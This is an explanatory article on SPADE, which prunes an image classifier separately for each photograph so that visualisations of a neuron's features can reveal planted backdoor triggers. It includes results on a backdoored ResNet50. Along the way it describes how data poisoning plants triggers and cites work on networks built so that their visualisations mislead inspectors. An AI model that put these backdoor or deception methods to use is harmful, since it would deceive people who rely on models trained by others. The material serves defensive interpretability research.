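# Separating mixed-feature neurons in backdoored neural networks

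## Backdoors, mixed-feature neurons and feature visualisation

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A *backdoored* classifier works normally unless a picture contains a particular pattern, the *trigger*, in which case it returns a label chosen in advance by whoever planted the backdoor. In *SPADE*, Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and Alistarh (2023) started with a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. They trained it a little further on a version of ImageNet in which some photographs carried a small fish emoji and the label "albatross". The network then usually output "albatross" both for photographs of the seabird and for photographs of other things with the fish emoji added.

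They then synthesised an image to maximise the activation of the part of the network that scores "albatross". The image was a jumble of bird and emoji in partly natural colours, and a person could recognise little in it.

### Inside the classifier

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a row of neurons. A *neuron* is a unit that computes one number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before. It multiplies each of those by a *weight*, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. For a whole layer at once, that is

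a′ = φ(Wa + b)

where a is the list of incoming activations, W the table of weights, b the list of constants and φ the non-linear function. The most common φ, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A weight amounts to a connection between two neurons, and a weight of zero amounts to no connection. Training consists of adjusting the weights, over very many labelled pictures, until the outputs agree with the labels.

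The last layer has one neuron for each class. This *class neuron* holds the network's score for its class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 class neurons, one of which is for albatrosses.

### Planting a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the classic description of the backdoor attack. A customer pays someone else to train a network, or downloads a trained one, then tests it on some of their own pictures and rejects it if it does badly. The attacker therefore needs the network to classify ordinary pictures about as accurately as the customer expects, but to misclassify pictures with the trigger.

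Poisoning the training data meets both. The attacker copies a share of the training images, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the label of their choice, and trains the network on both originals and copies. Training does not distinguish planted regularities from real ones, and the trigger strongly predicts the attacker's label in the poisoned data, so the weights shift until the trigger produces that label. Gu and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger, for all 90 ordered pairs of original and target digits. In the least successful case, 0.09% of the triggered digits did not receive the attacker's label. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

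*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, also lists malicious training code and direct changes to the weights as ways to insert a backdoor. It separates attacks that relabel the poisoned pictures from "clean-label" attacks, which leave the labels unchanged. The albatross network was backdoored with a relabelling attack.

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. *Clean accuracy* is accuracy on test pictures without the trigger. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered pictures that receive the attacker's label; *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, defines both in the same way. Neither means much alone, since a network that output "speed limit" for every road sign would have a perfect attack success rate. One of the road-sign networks that Gu and colleagues built, with a yellow square as its trigger, had a clean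 accuracy of 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honest network, and labelled 90.3% of the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and a backdoored network labelled the photograph "speed limit" with 95% confidence. (They removed the note afterwards.)

### Two inputs, one neuron

An attacker who could choose the architecture would keep the backdoor separate from the classifier. Gu and colleagues describe a design in which one network classifies the picture, another checks for the trigger, and a final merging layer overrides the classifier whenever the trigger is present. But the customer usually specifies the architecture and would easily notice an extra network, so the attacker can choose only the weights. The trigger detector therefore has to be part of the ordinary classifier and act through its ordinary outputs.

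For the fish emoji, that means the albatross neuron. A white seabird and a cartoon fish have no shape or texture in common that would let one detector do for both, yet each has to end in the same answer. In a much simplified form, the neuron's score is

S = uB + vF

where B is the activation of some earlier neuron that responds to albatrosses, F the activation of one that responds to the emoji, and u and v the weights that connect them to the class neuron. Strictly speaking, the network could also arrive at "albatross" by pushing the other 999 scores down whenever the fish appears, and leave the albatross neuron out of it. The traces of emoji in that neuron's own picture suggest that its score does rise.

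The simplified form assumes that bird and fish are still separate one step earlier, and some evidence supports this. In the digit networks, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters (small grids of weights that slide across the picture) that served only to detect the trigger. The road-sign networks had no such filters in their first layer, but three groups of neurons in their last convolutional layer (the last layer that uses sliding filters) were active only when the trigger was in the picture. If this holds more widely, a class neuron can be thoroughly mixed while the connections that feed it are not. Separating the neuron by cutting connections depends on this.

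### Mixed responses without an attacker

Mixed neurons also occur in networks that nobody has tampered with. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the ImageNet classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers found that it responds separately to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs, and to shiny car fronts, rather than to some subtle property that cats and cars share.

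A *mixed-feature neuron* is a neuron that responds to two or more unrelated things, and a *facet* is one of those things. The usual technical word is "polysemantic", which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reserves for neurons whose features are unrelated. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) uses the looser term "multifaceted" for any neuron that responds to several types of picture, however closely related.

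A feature is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear or a wheel. One common explanation for the mixing is that a network may need to represent more features than a layer has neurons. Features then have to share neurons, which is called superposition. Sharing does little harm if the features are rare, because they seldom appear in the same picture. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates the effect in small artificial networks and checks its predictions against real ones. As predicted, mixed and clean neurons occur in the same layer, and in InceptionV1 the mixed ones become more common in later layers, where features are more specific and so rarer. These observations fit the model, but they are weaker evidence than observing superposition directly.

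Neurons can also become mixed without crowding. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many neurons as features. In these networks, the random weights at the start of training can place two features on one neuron, and training can then keep them there. Observing that a neuron is mixed is therefore not enough to determine the cause.

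The other common explanation is that some labels cover varied images. The grocery-store neuron that Nguyen and colleagues studied has to respond to rows of fruit and to a shopfront across a car park, because people call both a grocery store.

A backdoor resembles the grocery store example more than it resembles crowding. By relabelling pictures, the attacker makes "albatross" a class with two kinds of member, and both kinds would still share one output even if the middle of the network had more neurons. The planted mixture is useful for research because the experimenter knows its parts. For the neuron that responds to cats and cars, researchers have to infer the facets from pictures and other evidence, with no independent list to check the pictures against. However, the planted mixture is artificial. An emoji is a crisp, uniform pattern that someone added late in training, and it may be easier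 to separate from a bird than whiskers are from car bonnets.

### Drawing what a neuron responds to

The technique that produced the muddled albatross is *feature visualisation*: synthesising an image by optimisation to excite a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to the class neurons of an ImageNet network. Their method looks for the image I that maximises

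S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S(I) is the class score and ‖I‖² the sum of the squared pixel values. The search works by gradient ascent. It starts from a blank image (others start from random noise), calculates for every pixel whether making it brighter or darker would raise the total, nudges all the pixels accordingly, and repeats. Ordinary training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights while the pictures stay fixed. Here the weights stay fixed and the picture changes.

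The method maximises a class's raw score rather than the probability the network assigns to it, because the probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall. A search that maximised the probability could therefore succeed by making the image look less like the other classes, without making it look more like the target class. Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising the probability and got less prominent images.

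The term λ‖I‖² is a *regulariser*, a penalty that keeps the search away from unwanted kinds of image, and λ sets its weight. Some regularisation is necessary. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a widely used guide to the technique, shows that ascent without it ends in fine-grained noise that excites the neuron strongly but means nothing to a person. Common remedies are to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at each step so that only robust patterns survive. Each has a drawback. Penalising fine detail, for example, also blurs real edges. A stronger remedy is to confine the search to images that a second, generative network can produce. This gives the most lifelike results, but makes it unclear how much of the picture comes from the neuron and how much from the generator.

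A *saliency map* uses the same derivative for another purpose. Simonyan and colleagues take an existing photograph and, without changing it, calculate once how sensitive the class score is to each pixel, then display the sizes of those sensitivities as a map. For a picture of a dog with the fish emoji, a good map for "albatross" should highlight the fish. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) explain that a saliency map is meant to explain the response to an individual input, while a feature visualisation is meant to explain the general sensitivity of a unit. This difference matters when inspecting a suspect network, because if nobody knows the trigger, there is no triggered photograph to map, whereas feature visualisation needs no photograph.

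### Why the picture blends, or leaves something out

For example, both weights in S = uB + vF might be 1, with a complete bird raising B to 10 and a complete emoji raising F to 10. An image of only the bird would then score 10, and an image containing both in full would score 20. The blended image therefore maximises S, and a better optimiser would only find it more reliably.

In practice, the image tends to jumble parts of the bird and the fish. The push on each pixel is the sum of a push towards the bird and a push towards the fish, and the objective doesn't specify which should dominate in each area. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that different areas therefore drift towards fragments of different facets, which would explain why earlier visualisations of bell peppers had implausible mixtures of colour. Their experiments support this, as starting the ascent from the average of 15 similar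 photographs tended to produce one kind of pepper.

The ascent can also miss a facet altogether. If the starting noise leaves F's incoming sum well below zero, ReLU sets F's output to zero, small changes to the pixels don't alter it, and the fish contributes nothing to the gradient. The ascent then favours the bird from the start and may continue to do so, particularly when the regulariser limits how much the image can hold. The facets may also exclude each other. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network whose inputs were points on a plane. They trained it to output 1 inside either of two non-overlapping circles, one larger than the other, and −1 elsewhere. The visualisations always landed near the centre of the larger circle and gave no sign of the smaller one.

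Running the search again may not help. According to Nguyen and colleagues, an early study by Erhan and others in 2009 found that many different random starts usually led to the same final image. For a backdoored network, a missing facet is arguably worse than a blend, because a mix of feathers and emoji at least looks odd, while a clear picture of an albatross can make a neuron that also responds to a fish sticker seem normal.

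### Cutting connections and silencing neurons

Setting v to zero fixes the simplified neuron, because the ascent then produces only a bird. Setting weights to zero is called *pruning*. The original network is the *dense model*, and the fraction of a layer's weights that pruning has removed is the layer's *sparsity*. A real network has millions of weights, and nobody knows which of them act like v. SPADE uses a single picture to choose which weights to prune, removing the connections that matter least to how the network processes that picture.

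In *ablation*, the researcher silences a whole neuron by setting its activation to zero or another fixed value, then measures how the output changes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) distinguishes methods that observe a network from methods that intervene in it, and ablation is an intervention. A feature visualisation that contains a fish suggests that the neuron has something to do with the trigger. The evidence is much stronger if silencing the neuron makes the attack success rate fall sharply while clean accuracy barely changes.

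The first question is whether pruning for one image can separate the facets of a mixed-feature neuron, so that a photograph of an albatross produces a picture of the bird and a photograph with the emoji produces a picture of the fish. The second is how far anyone can trust such pictures when the network comes from someone with a reason to deceive. This is a practical concern because Geirhos and colleagues have built networks whose feature visualisations show whatever the builder chooses, including the Mona Lisa, while the networks still classify ordinary photographs almost exactly as before.

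## How pruning for one image separates a neuron's features

To separate the albatross neuron's two facets, SPADE has to find the weights that act like v, the emoji's weight in the simplified neuron S = uB + vF. It relies on which neurons stay inactive for the chosen picture. When the network processes an ordinary photograph of an albatross, the neurons that detect the fish emoji output almost nothing, so deleting the connections leading from them barely changes the result. For a photograph of a dog with the emoji on it, the bird detectors output almost nothing, so SPADE can delete their connections instead. Each photograph therefore has its own pruned network, called its *trace*.

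### From photograph to trace

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues posted the method in October 2023 and presented a revised version, with a much faster variant, at a conference in July 2024. The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose the image to explain.
2. Make a batch of randomly altered copies of it.
3. Run the batch through the dense model. For each layer, record the inputs X (a table with one row per incoming neuron and one column per copy) and the outputs Y.
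4. For each layer, look for a table of weights W that is mostly zeros and still turns X into something close to Y.
5. Put these sparse weights in place of the originals, which gives the trace.
6. Apply any method for feature visualisation or saliency maps to the trace, as if it were the original network.

In symbols, step 4 is to

minimise ‖WX − Y‖² subject to ‖W‖₀ ≤ (1 − s)K

where K is the number of weights in the layer, s the sparsity and ‖W‖₀ the number of weights that are not zero. The expression ‖WX − Y‖² adds up the squared differences between new and old outputs, over all the layer's neurons and all the copies. (The constants b stay as they were and drop out.) Soltani Moakhar and colleagues write the limit as K·S and call S the sparsity target. Taken literally, a target of 0.99 would then keep 99% of the weights, but elsewhere they use 0.99 to mean removing 99%, and the formula above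 follows that usage.

Most of their experiments use ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier. Its last layer connects 2,048 neurons to the 1,000 class neurons, so K is about two million. At a sparsity of 0.99, about 20,000 weights remain, or 20 per class on average. Convolutional layers fit the same formula, with each filter as a row of W and each position where the filter is applied as a column of X.

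For ResNet50, the copies differ from the original in brightness and hue, and each shows a random crop of between 20% and 100% of the picture. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues made 10,240 copies of every photograph in their largest experiment. The smallest crops can leave out the emoji, and the network may then give a different answer. The procedure still works because it never uses the network's answer, but some copies of a triggered photograph provide no information about the trigger.

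More generally, the procedure separates what is in the photograph from what is absent, without distinguishing objects from triggers. A trace for the dog with the emoji keeps connections that process the dog, the grass behind it and the fish. If someone put the emoji on a photograph of an albatross, both facets would be active and the trace would probably keep both.

The solver prunes each layer separately, using inputs recorded from the dense model. The choice of class neuron therefore does not affect which connections survive in earlier layers, so one trace can be used to visualise any of the 1,000 class neurons. However, errors can build up because each layer in the finished trace receives the outputs of other pruned layers, which differ slightly from the inputs used to fit it. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also tried pruning the layers in sequence, fitting each one using the outputs of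 the pruned layers before it. This did no better at locating planted triggers, so they kept the simpler method.

Feature visualisation normally produces one picture per neuron. With traces, it produces a separate picture of each neuron for each photograph. Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues describe this as using a global method locally. They have published their code and a backdoored network to try it on.

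### A neuron with two inputs

Suppose that a class neuron computes

1 × bird + 2 × emoji

and that the limit on weights allows it to keep only one. Two altered copies of a clean albatross photograph produce the inputs (bird, emoji) = (3, 0.1) and (2, 0.2). The emoji detector is not at exactly zero, because real detectors respond a little to all sorts of things. The dense neuron outputs 3.2 and 2.4.

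If only the bird weight is kept, its best value is 1.11, which gives outputs of 3.32 and 2.22 and a total squared error of 0.05. If only the emoji weight is kept, it has to rise from 2 to 16 to make up for the missing bird weight. The outputs are then 1.6 and 3.2, which are in the wrong order, and the total squared error is 3.2, so pruning keeps the bird weight.

Two copies of a triggered photograph produce the inputs (0.1, 4) and (0.2, 3), and the dense neuron outputs 8.1 and 6.2. The emoji weight alone reproduces these outputs almost exactly, while the bird weight alone reproduces them poorly, even when raised to 41.

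| Photograph | Weight kept | Its new value | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean albatross | bird | 1.11 | 0.05 |
| Clean albatross | emoji | 16 | 3.2 |
| Triggered | bird | 41 | 20 |
| Triggered | emoji | 2.04 | 0.01 |

We can visualise the neuron by finding the input of length 1 that excites it most. For a weighted sum, this input points in the same direction as the weights. For the dense neuron it is (0.45, 0.89), a blend of bird and emoji. For the trace of the clean photograph it is (1, 0), which is all bird, and for the trace of the triggered photograph it is (0, 1), which is all emoji.

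The separation depends on the photograph. *Magnitude pruning*, the standard simple method, removes the smallest weights without using any input. It would delete the bird weight of 1 before the emoji weight of 2, whatever photograph someone wanted to explain.

The example also shows why altered copies are needed. With only the first copy of the albatross, (3, 0.1), and its output of 3.2, a bird weight of 3.2/3 (about 1.07) gives zero error on its own, and so does an emoji weight of 32. The formula gives no reason to prefer either. A second copy helps only if it changes the two inputs by different proportions. If it halved both, to (1.5, 0.05), the two weights would still fit exactly.

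A real layer needs many more than two copies, because a neuron with 2,048 inputs has many exact fits until X has at least 2,048 sufficiently different columns. The last layer of ResNet50 gets one column from each copy, so it needs at least 2,048 copies. Convolutional layers get many columns from each copy. Making many copies also helps because weights fitted to many versions of a picture should also suit other pictures close to it.

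If the neuron received the bird and emoji features through one mixed input instead of two, pruning would have to separate them among the connections that feed that input. SPADE can do this because it prunes the earlier layers too.

It is less certain that the method helps in real networks because it separates facets. In 2023, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues stated outright that pruning removes the connections for absent concepts and keeps those for the concept in the image. In the 2024 version, they call this a conjecture and ask for more evidence. They also suggest a compatible explanation, that pruning makes the gradients less noisy by removing connections irrelevant to the image.

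### Removing weights one at a time

Trying every possible set of surviving weights is easy with two weights but infeasible with two million. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. SPADE therefore uses an existing solver, OBC, to find a good approximate answer. Frantar, Singh and Alistarh (2022) designed OBC in *Optimal Brain Compression* to make networks smaller and faster, not to explain them.

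OBC removes one weight at a time, always the one that costs least, and adjusts the others after each removal. It works from the matrix

H = 2XXᵀ

which has one row and one column for each input. Each entry multiplies the activations of two inputs, adds up the products over the copies and doubles the sum. H is also the matrix of second derivatives of the squared error, known as the Hessian. For one neuron with weights w, the solver repeats three steps:

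1. Calculate w_p² / [H⁻¹]_pp for every remaining weight w_p, and remove the weight with the smallest value. [H⁻¹]_pp is the p-th entry on the diagonal of the inverse of H.
2. Add −(w_p / [H⁻¹]_pp) · H⁻¹_{:,p} to the neuron's weights, where H⁻¹_{:,p} is the p-th column of the inverse. This sets w_p to zero and shifts the others to compensate as well as possible.
3. Delete input p from H and update the inverse.

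For the clean albatross, H is the matrix with rows (26, 1.4) and (1.4, 0.1), and the diagonal entries of its inverse are 0.156 for the bird and 40.6 for the emoji. Removing the bird scores 1²/0.156 = 6.4, and removing the emoji scores 2²/40.6 = 0.098. Pruning removes the emoji weight because its score is lower, and step 2 raises the bird weight from 1 to 1.11. For the triggered photograph, the scores are 0.02 for removing the bird and 40 for removing the emoji. Each score is exactly twice the error after refitting in the table above, so the formula can be used to calculate the error a removal would cause without carrying it out.

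The formula goes back to work by Hassibi and Stork in the early 1990s on networks with a few hundred weights. They applied it to the error of a whole network, where it is approximate. For a single layer it is exact, because the squared error is quadratic in the weights and starts at its minimum of zero. Removing weights greedily is still an approximation, because the weight whose removal adds the least error now may be one that would have been useful after later removals.

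A missing connection is weak evidence that its neuron played no part in processing the image. The score's term 1/[H⁻¹]_pp measures how much of input p's activity, over the copies, the other inputs cannot reproduce. It is small when the input is near zero, as the emoji detector is for a clean photograph, but also when the input is strong and another input varies in step with it. If two neurons both respond to feathers, the solver may delete the connection from one and shift its weight to the other. The surviving connections also have new values, so the trace differs from the original network by more than its missing connections. At high sparsity, the remaining weights may have to compensate for many deleted ones.

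Applying the old formula directly to a whole layer would take a number of steps proportional to the fourth power of the number of weights, and many layers have over a million. Frantar and colleagues reduce this with two observations. Removing a weight from one neuron doesn't change the outputs of the layer's other neurons, so the solver can treat each neuron separately. All the neurons in a layer also have the same inputs, so they start from the same H. In step 3, a single round of elimination updates the inverse, so the solver doesn't have to recompute it after every removal. After the solver has worked through every neuron and recorded how much error each removal adds, it chooses the removals that add the least error across the whole layer. Some neurons therefore keep many more connections than others.

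Sometimes H has no inverse, as in the single-copy example, where either weight fits exactly. Frantar and colleagues recommend using more altered copies, or adding a small constant to the diagonal of H, which they call dampening. Dampening in effect penalises changes to the weights. In the single-copy example it would favour the bird, because keeping only the emoji would mean raising its weight from 2 to 32. Dampening therefore breaks the tie based on how much the weights change, without any further information about the photograph.

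### A faster solver

OBC is slow. The 2024 version of SPADE takes about 16 and a half minutes per image for ResNet50, and only 41 seconds of that is spent running the copies through the network and calculating H. Most of the rest is probably spent on a few layers, since OBC's running time grows with the cube of the number of inputs per neuron. In a closely related task, Frantar and colleagues found that three layers near the end of ResNet50, with about 4,500 inputs per neuron, took about three quarters of the running time. In 2023, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues suggested saving time by pruning only the final layers. With OBC the saving may be modest, because the slowest layers are among those that would still be pruned.

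*FastSPADE* replaces only the solver, using one that Frantar and Alistarh (2023) developed for language models in *SparseGPT*. They used it to prune a model with 175 billion weights in about four hours on a single graphics processor.

OBC spends much of its time computing inverse matrices, because it removes each neuron's weights in a different order and so needs a separate series of inverses for each neuron. SparseGPT goes through the inputs in the same fixed order for every neuron. At each input, it removes the weights selected for pruning and then drops that input from the matrix, so the whole layer can share one series of inverses. However, it can compensate for a removal only by adjusting weights it has not yet reached.

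If the solver in the two-input example reaches the bird weight before the emoji weight, the result for the triggered photograph does not change. The solver removes the bird weight and raises the emoji weight, which it has not yet reached, to 2.04. For the clean photograph, it keeps the bird weight, fixed at 1, and then removes the emoji weight. The right weight still survives, but the error is 0.20 rather than 0.05 because no later weight is left to adjust.

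Frantar and Alistarh measured this loss on a language model with 2.7 billion weights at 50% sparsity. With the same weights removed, the errors were on average about 20% larger than with full adjustment. The loss could be different at 99% sparsity, where a neuron has few weights left to share the adjustment.

SparseGPT also restricts which weights can be removed. It selects weights in blocks of 128 inputs and removes the same fraction from each block. At 99% sparsity, a block containing most of the fish detectors would lose 99% of its weights, just like a block with none. OBC has no such rule, so nearly all the weights it removes can come from places where the photograph produces little activity.

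In return, FastSPADE takes 23 seconds per image instead of 16 and a half minutes, and Soltani Moakhar and colleagues cut this to 3 seconds by pruning for 25 images at once. They ran FastSPADE on 21,121 photographs in about 120 hours of processor time. At the slower speed, the same job would take one processor about eight months.

### How much to remove from each layer

The formula for step 4 takes the sparsity s as given, and each layer needs its own value. The facets stay mixed if s is too low, and the trace no longer behaves like the original network if s is too high.

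Soltani Moakhar and colleagues choose each layer's sparsity by testing how well the resulting saliency map picks out a planted trigger. They take about 100 pictures in which an emoji has changed the network's answer, and measure how much higher the emoji's pixels score on the map than the rest. They try sparsities of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 90, 95 and 99% for the last layer and keep the one with the best average result. With that value fixed, they tune the second-to-last layer, and so on back to the first. For 50 layers, this means testing 400 settings instead of all 8⁵⁰ combinations, but it can miss combinations that only work together.

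They do this once and then use the same sparsities for every image. The layers are pruned independently, so changing one doesn't require pruning all the later ones again, as it would if pruning ran in sequence. OBC also records its removals in order, so a single run gives a layer's weights at every sparsity.

In ResNet50, the search leaves the early layers fairly dense and removes 95% or more of the connections from some of the last ones. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues think that neurons in late layers combine more features, so any one image needs a smaller share of their connections. This fits ResNet50, but in ConvNeXt, a more recent design, the middle layers lose the most. The early layers may also stay dense because errors there pass through all the later layers.

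The best sparsities also vary a lot with the saliency method, so the tuned trace depends on which method is used. This is a slight problem for the idea that a trace records how the network processed an image, since that processing cannot depend on a method applied afterwards.

An auditor with a suspect network cannot tune on a trigger they have not yet found. They could plant their own triggers in a copy of the network and tune on those, or they could use a score that needs no trigger, such as the *insertion* score. To compute it, one adds the pixels of a clean photograph to a blank image, starting with those the saliency map ranks highest, and records how quickly the network's confidence in its answer rises. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tuned FastSPADE this way as well.

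Simpler settings can be good enough. One rule raises sparsity linearly from 0 in the first layer to 99% in the last. It improves saliency maps with the OBC solver but fails with FastSPADE, perhaps because a less accurate solver needs more careful settings. Tuning on only 30 pictures also works, with slightly lower accuracy. The researchers did no tuning for the visualisations in their study with human raters, and set the last of ResNet50's four main blocks of layers to 99% sparsity.

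### One sparse layer for every image

*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) had already used sparsity to make classifiers easier to inspect, but with one sparse network for all images. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues call this method *Sparse FC* (for "fully connected", the type of layer involved) and compare SPADE with it throughout.

Sparse FC leaves every layer except the last unchanged and treats the activations that reach the last layer as fixed features. It then fits a new last layer to labelled images, with a penalty on the weights called the *elastic net*. In its simplest form, this minimises

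(1/2N)‖Xᵀβ + β₀ − y‖² + λ[(1 − α)·½‖β‖₂² + α‖β‖₁]

where β is the list of weights for one class, β₀ a constant, y the correct labels, N the number of images and λ the strength of the penalty. ‖β‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights and ‖β‖₁ the sum of their absolute values, and α sets the balance between the two. The absolute values produce the zeros. A squared penalty hardly affects a weight that is already small, whereas the absolute value costs the same for each bit of weight, down to the last, so a feature that contributes too little ends at exactly zero.

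Wong and colleagues start with a λ so large that every weight is zero, then lower it in stages to produce a series of layers from empty to dense. They pick the sparsest layer whose accuracy is within 5% of the best. For ImageNet, each class then depends on 20 to 30 features instead of 2,048, and accuracy falls from 74.03% to 72.24%. Most of the sparse layer's accuracy comes from its few strongest weights. With only the ten strongest features per class, it reaches 69.78%, compared with 58.46% for the original layer. The sparse layer also makes the model easier for people to predict. After seeing pictures of five of a class's features, people correctly picked which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense layer, which is hardly better than guessing.

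This helps with the number of features behind a class, but it doesn't separate two kinds of member within a class. In the two-input example, if one weight has to serve for all four copies, clean and triggered, keeping the emoji weight leaves an error of 12.9 and keeping the bird weight leaves 99.3. Both are far above the errors of 0.05 and 0.01 that separate traces allow. A single network that has to answer "albatross" for both birds and fish emojis needs both weights, so a visualisation of its albatross neuron can still blend the two.

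The methods also fit to different targets. SPADE fits each layer to the network's own outputs, whereas Sparse FC fits the last layer to the correct labels. An auditor using Sparse FC on a backdoored network would probably refit that layer on clean photographs, in which the fish never predicts an albatross. Keeping the fish's weight would then not improve the fit, so the auditor might accidentally remove part of the backdoor before inspecting the network.

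Sparse FC has the advantage that it only needs to be run once, while SPADE must be run for each image. In 2023, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues reported that Sparse FC took 40 hours on ResNet50, and SPADE took 41 minutes per image on the same type of processor. At those speeds, SPADE takes less total time for up to 58 images. With FastSPADE, that limit is in the thousands.

### What the trace preserves

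The fit in step 4 keeps each layer's outputs close to the originals for one photograph and its copies. It treats all the neurons in a layer alike, so it gives no special protection to the albatross neuron when that is the one under study. It also doesn't check the network's final prediction. In 2023, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues checked this separately for ResNet50 and found that the pruned and dense networks made the same prediction 96.5% of the time. To achieve this, they had to recalibrate the batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using stored averages that pruning had made outdated. An unchanged prediction is also a fairly weak test, since a network can reach "albatross" in more than one way.

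Pruning for one picture guarantees nothing about the output for others. In the example, the trace for the clean albatross has a bird weight of 1.11 and no emoji weight. Given the first triggered copy, (0.1, 4), it outputs 0.11, where the dense neuron outputs 8.1. The trace for the triggered photograph fails in the opposite way, outputting 0.2 for a clean albatross instead of 3.2. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues say they don't intend these networks for classifying pictures.

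The first failure is the serious one for an auditor, because a trace made from a clean photograph can lose the backdoor. The visualisation will then show an ordinary bird even if the dense network responds to the fish. SPADE can show the auditor the fish only if the trace is made from a photograph that already contains it.

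## Tests on models with planted triggers

Saliency maps are usually hard to check because nobody knows in advance which pixels the network relied on. If a network labels a photograph "albatross" and the map highlights the sky, the map may be wrong, or the network may have learned to associate albatrosses with sky. Comparing the map with a box drawn around the bird doesn't show which, because the box marks where the bird is rather than what the network used.

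A planted trigger provides a known right answer for checking a map. Suppose a backdoored network correctly labels a photograph of a dog, but labels it "albatross" once someone adds a fish emoji. The emoji caused the change, and nothing else in the picture is much evidence for an albatross, so a good map for "albatross" should rank the emoji's pixels above all others.

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested SPADE mainly on models with planted triggers. They credit the idea to *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023), which used planted triggers to compare interpretability tools. However, *What Do You See?* (Lin and Lee, 2020) had already used them to evaluate seven saliency methods on 36 backdoored networks. Six of the seven failed to highlight the whole trigger. The methods may have been at fault, but a network may also need only part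 of a trigger, such as the stripes of the fish, in which case a map that leaves out the tail is correct. We know the evidence lies inside the patch, but not how it is distributed there.

In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) also require that the trigger alone account for the change of label, so they use backdoors that work up to 100% of the time. The backdoors in the SPADE experiments work less often, but Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested only on pictures that the network labelled correctly without the emoji and gave the attacker's label once they added it. The emoji caused the change of label in those pictures, but the results don't cover pictures on which the attack failed.

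### The backdoored network

The main experiments use four emoji triggers. Two work on any photograph and should make the network label it "bullfrog" or "albatross". The other two work on only one class each, making the network label wallets as orangutans and red wolves as geese. Casper and colleagues had used the same four pairs, with a smiley for the bullfrog, a clownfish for the albatross, a green star for the orangutan and a strawberry for the goose.

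For each trigger, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues randomly picked 400 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs and changed their labels. They then trained an ordinary ResNet50 for six more epochs (passes through the training data). In each epoch, they pasted the emoji at a new random position, varied its colours and added noise, so that the network could not memorise a position or an exact set of pixels.

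The resulting network has a clean accuracy of 80.0% and an attack success rate of 73.2%. Casper and colleagues used much the same method with only two epochs and reached success rates of 92% to 98% for the four emojis. Implanting these and eight other triggers lowered their network's clean accuracy by 2.9 points. It is not clear why the SPADE backdoors are weaker.

### Scoring a map

The score for a map is its *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen pixel from the emoji has higher saliency than one chosen randomly from the rest of the picture. A perfect map scores 100% and a random one about 50%.

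AUC scores in the low nineties are less impressive than they sound. In Casper and colleagues' set-up, the emoji measures 64 × 64 pixels and the picture 224 × 224, so the emoji has 4,096 pixels and the rest of the picture has 46,080. At an AUC of 91%, the average emoji pixel ranks below 9% of the pixels outside the emoji, which is about 4,100, or roughly as many as the emoji contains. At 96.5%, it ranks below about 1,600.

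The AUC depends only on how the pixels rank by saliency, so it can compare saliency methods whose scores are on different scales. But it doesn't measure how much the emoji stands out, so a map in which the emoji is only slightly brighter than everything else can score 100%, even though a person might not notice the difference.

### Results on ImageNet

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues combined SPADE with ten saliency methods. The table gives the average AUC, in percent, over 111 triggered images, as reported in the 2024 version of their paper. The methods that gain most from SPADE come first. The table also includes Sparse FC, which uses the same sparse last layer for every image.

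| Saliency method | Dense | Sparse FC | FastSPADE | SPADE | Gain from SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 85.44 | 85.59 | 90.61 | 95.10 | 9.66 |
| LRP | 90.81 | 93.99 | 98.03 | 99.21 | 8.40 |
| Raw gradient | 87.87 | 88.05 | 93.91 | 96.21 | 8.34 |
| Occlusion | 88.29 | 87.84 | 90.90 | 95.40 | 7.11 |
| GradientSHAP | 89.51 | 89.82 | 93.80 | 96.03 | 6.52 |
| Integrated Gradients | 89.61 | 89.89 | 93.55 | 96.10 | 6.49 |
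| LIME | 90.69 | 91.83 | 93.94 | 95.47 | 4.78 |
| DeepLift | 94.10 | 94.21 | 95.07 | 96.55 | 2.45 |
| Guided Backprop | 95.73 | 95.82 | 95.81 | 97.08 | 1.35 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 98.03 | 98.00 | 97.75 | 98.37 | 0.34 |
| Average | 91.01 | 91.50 | 94.34 | 96.55 | 5.54 |

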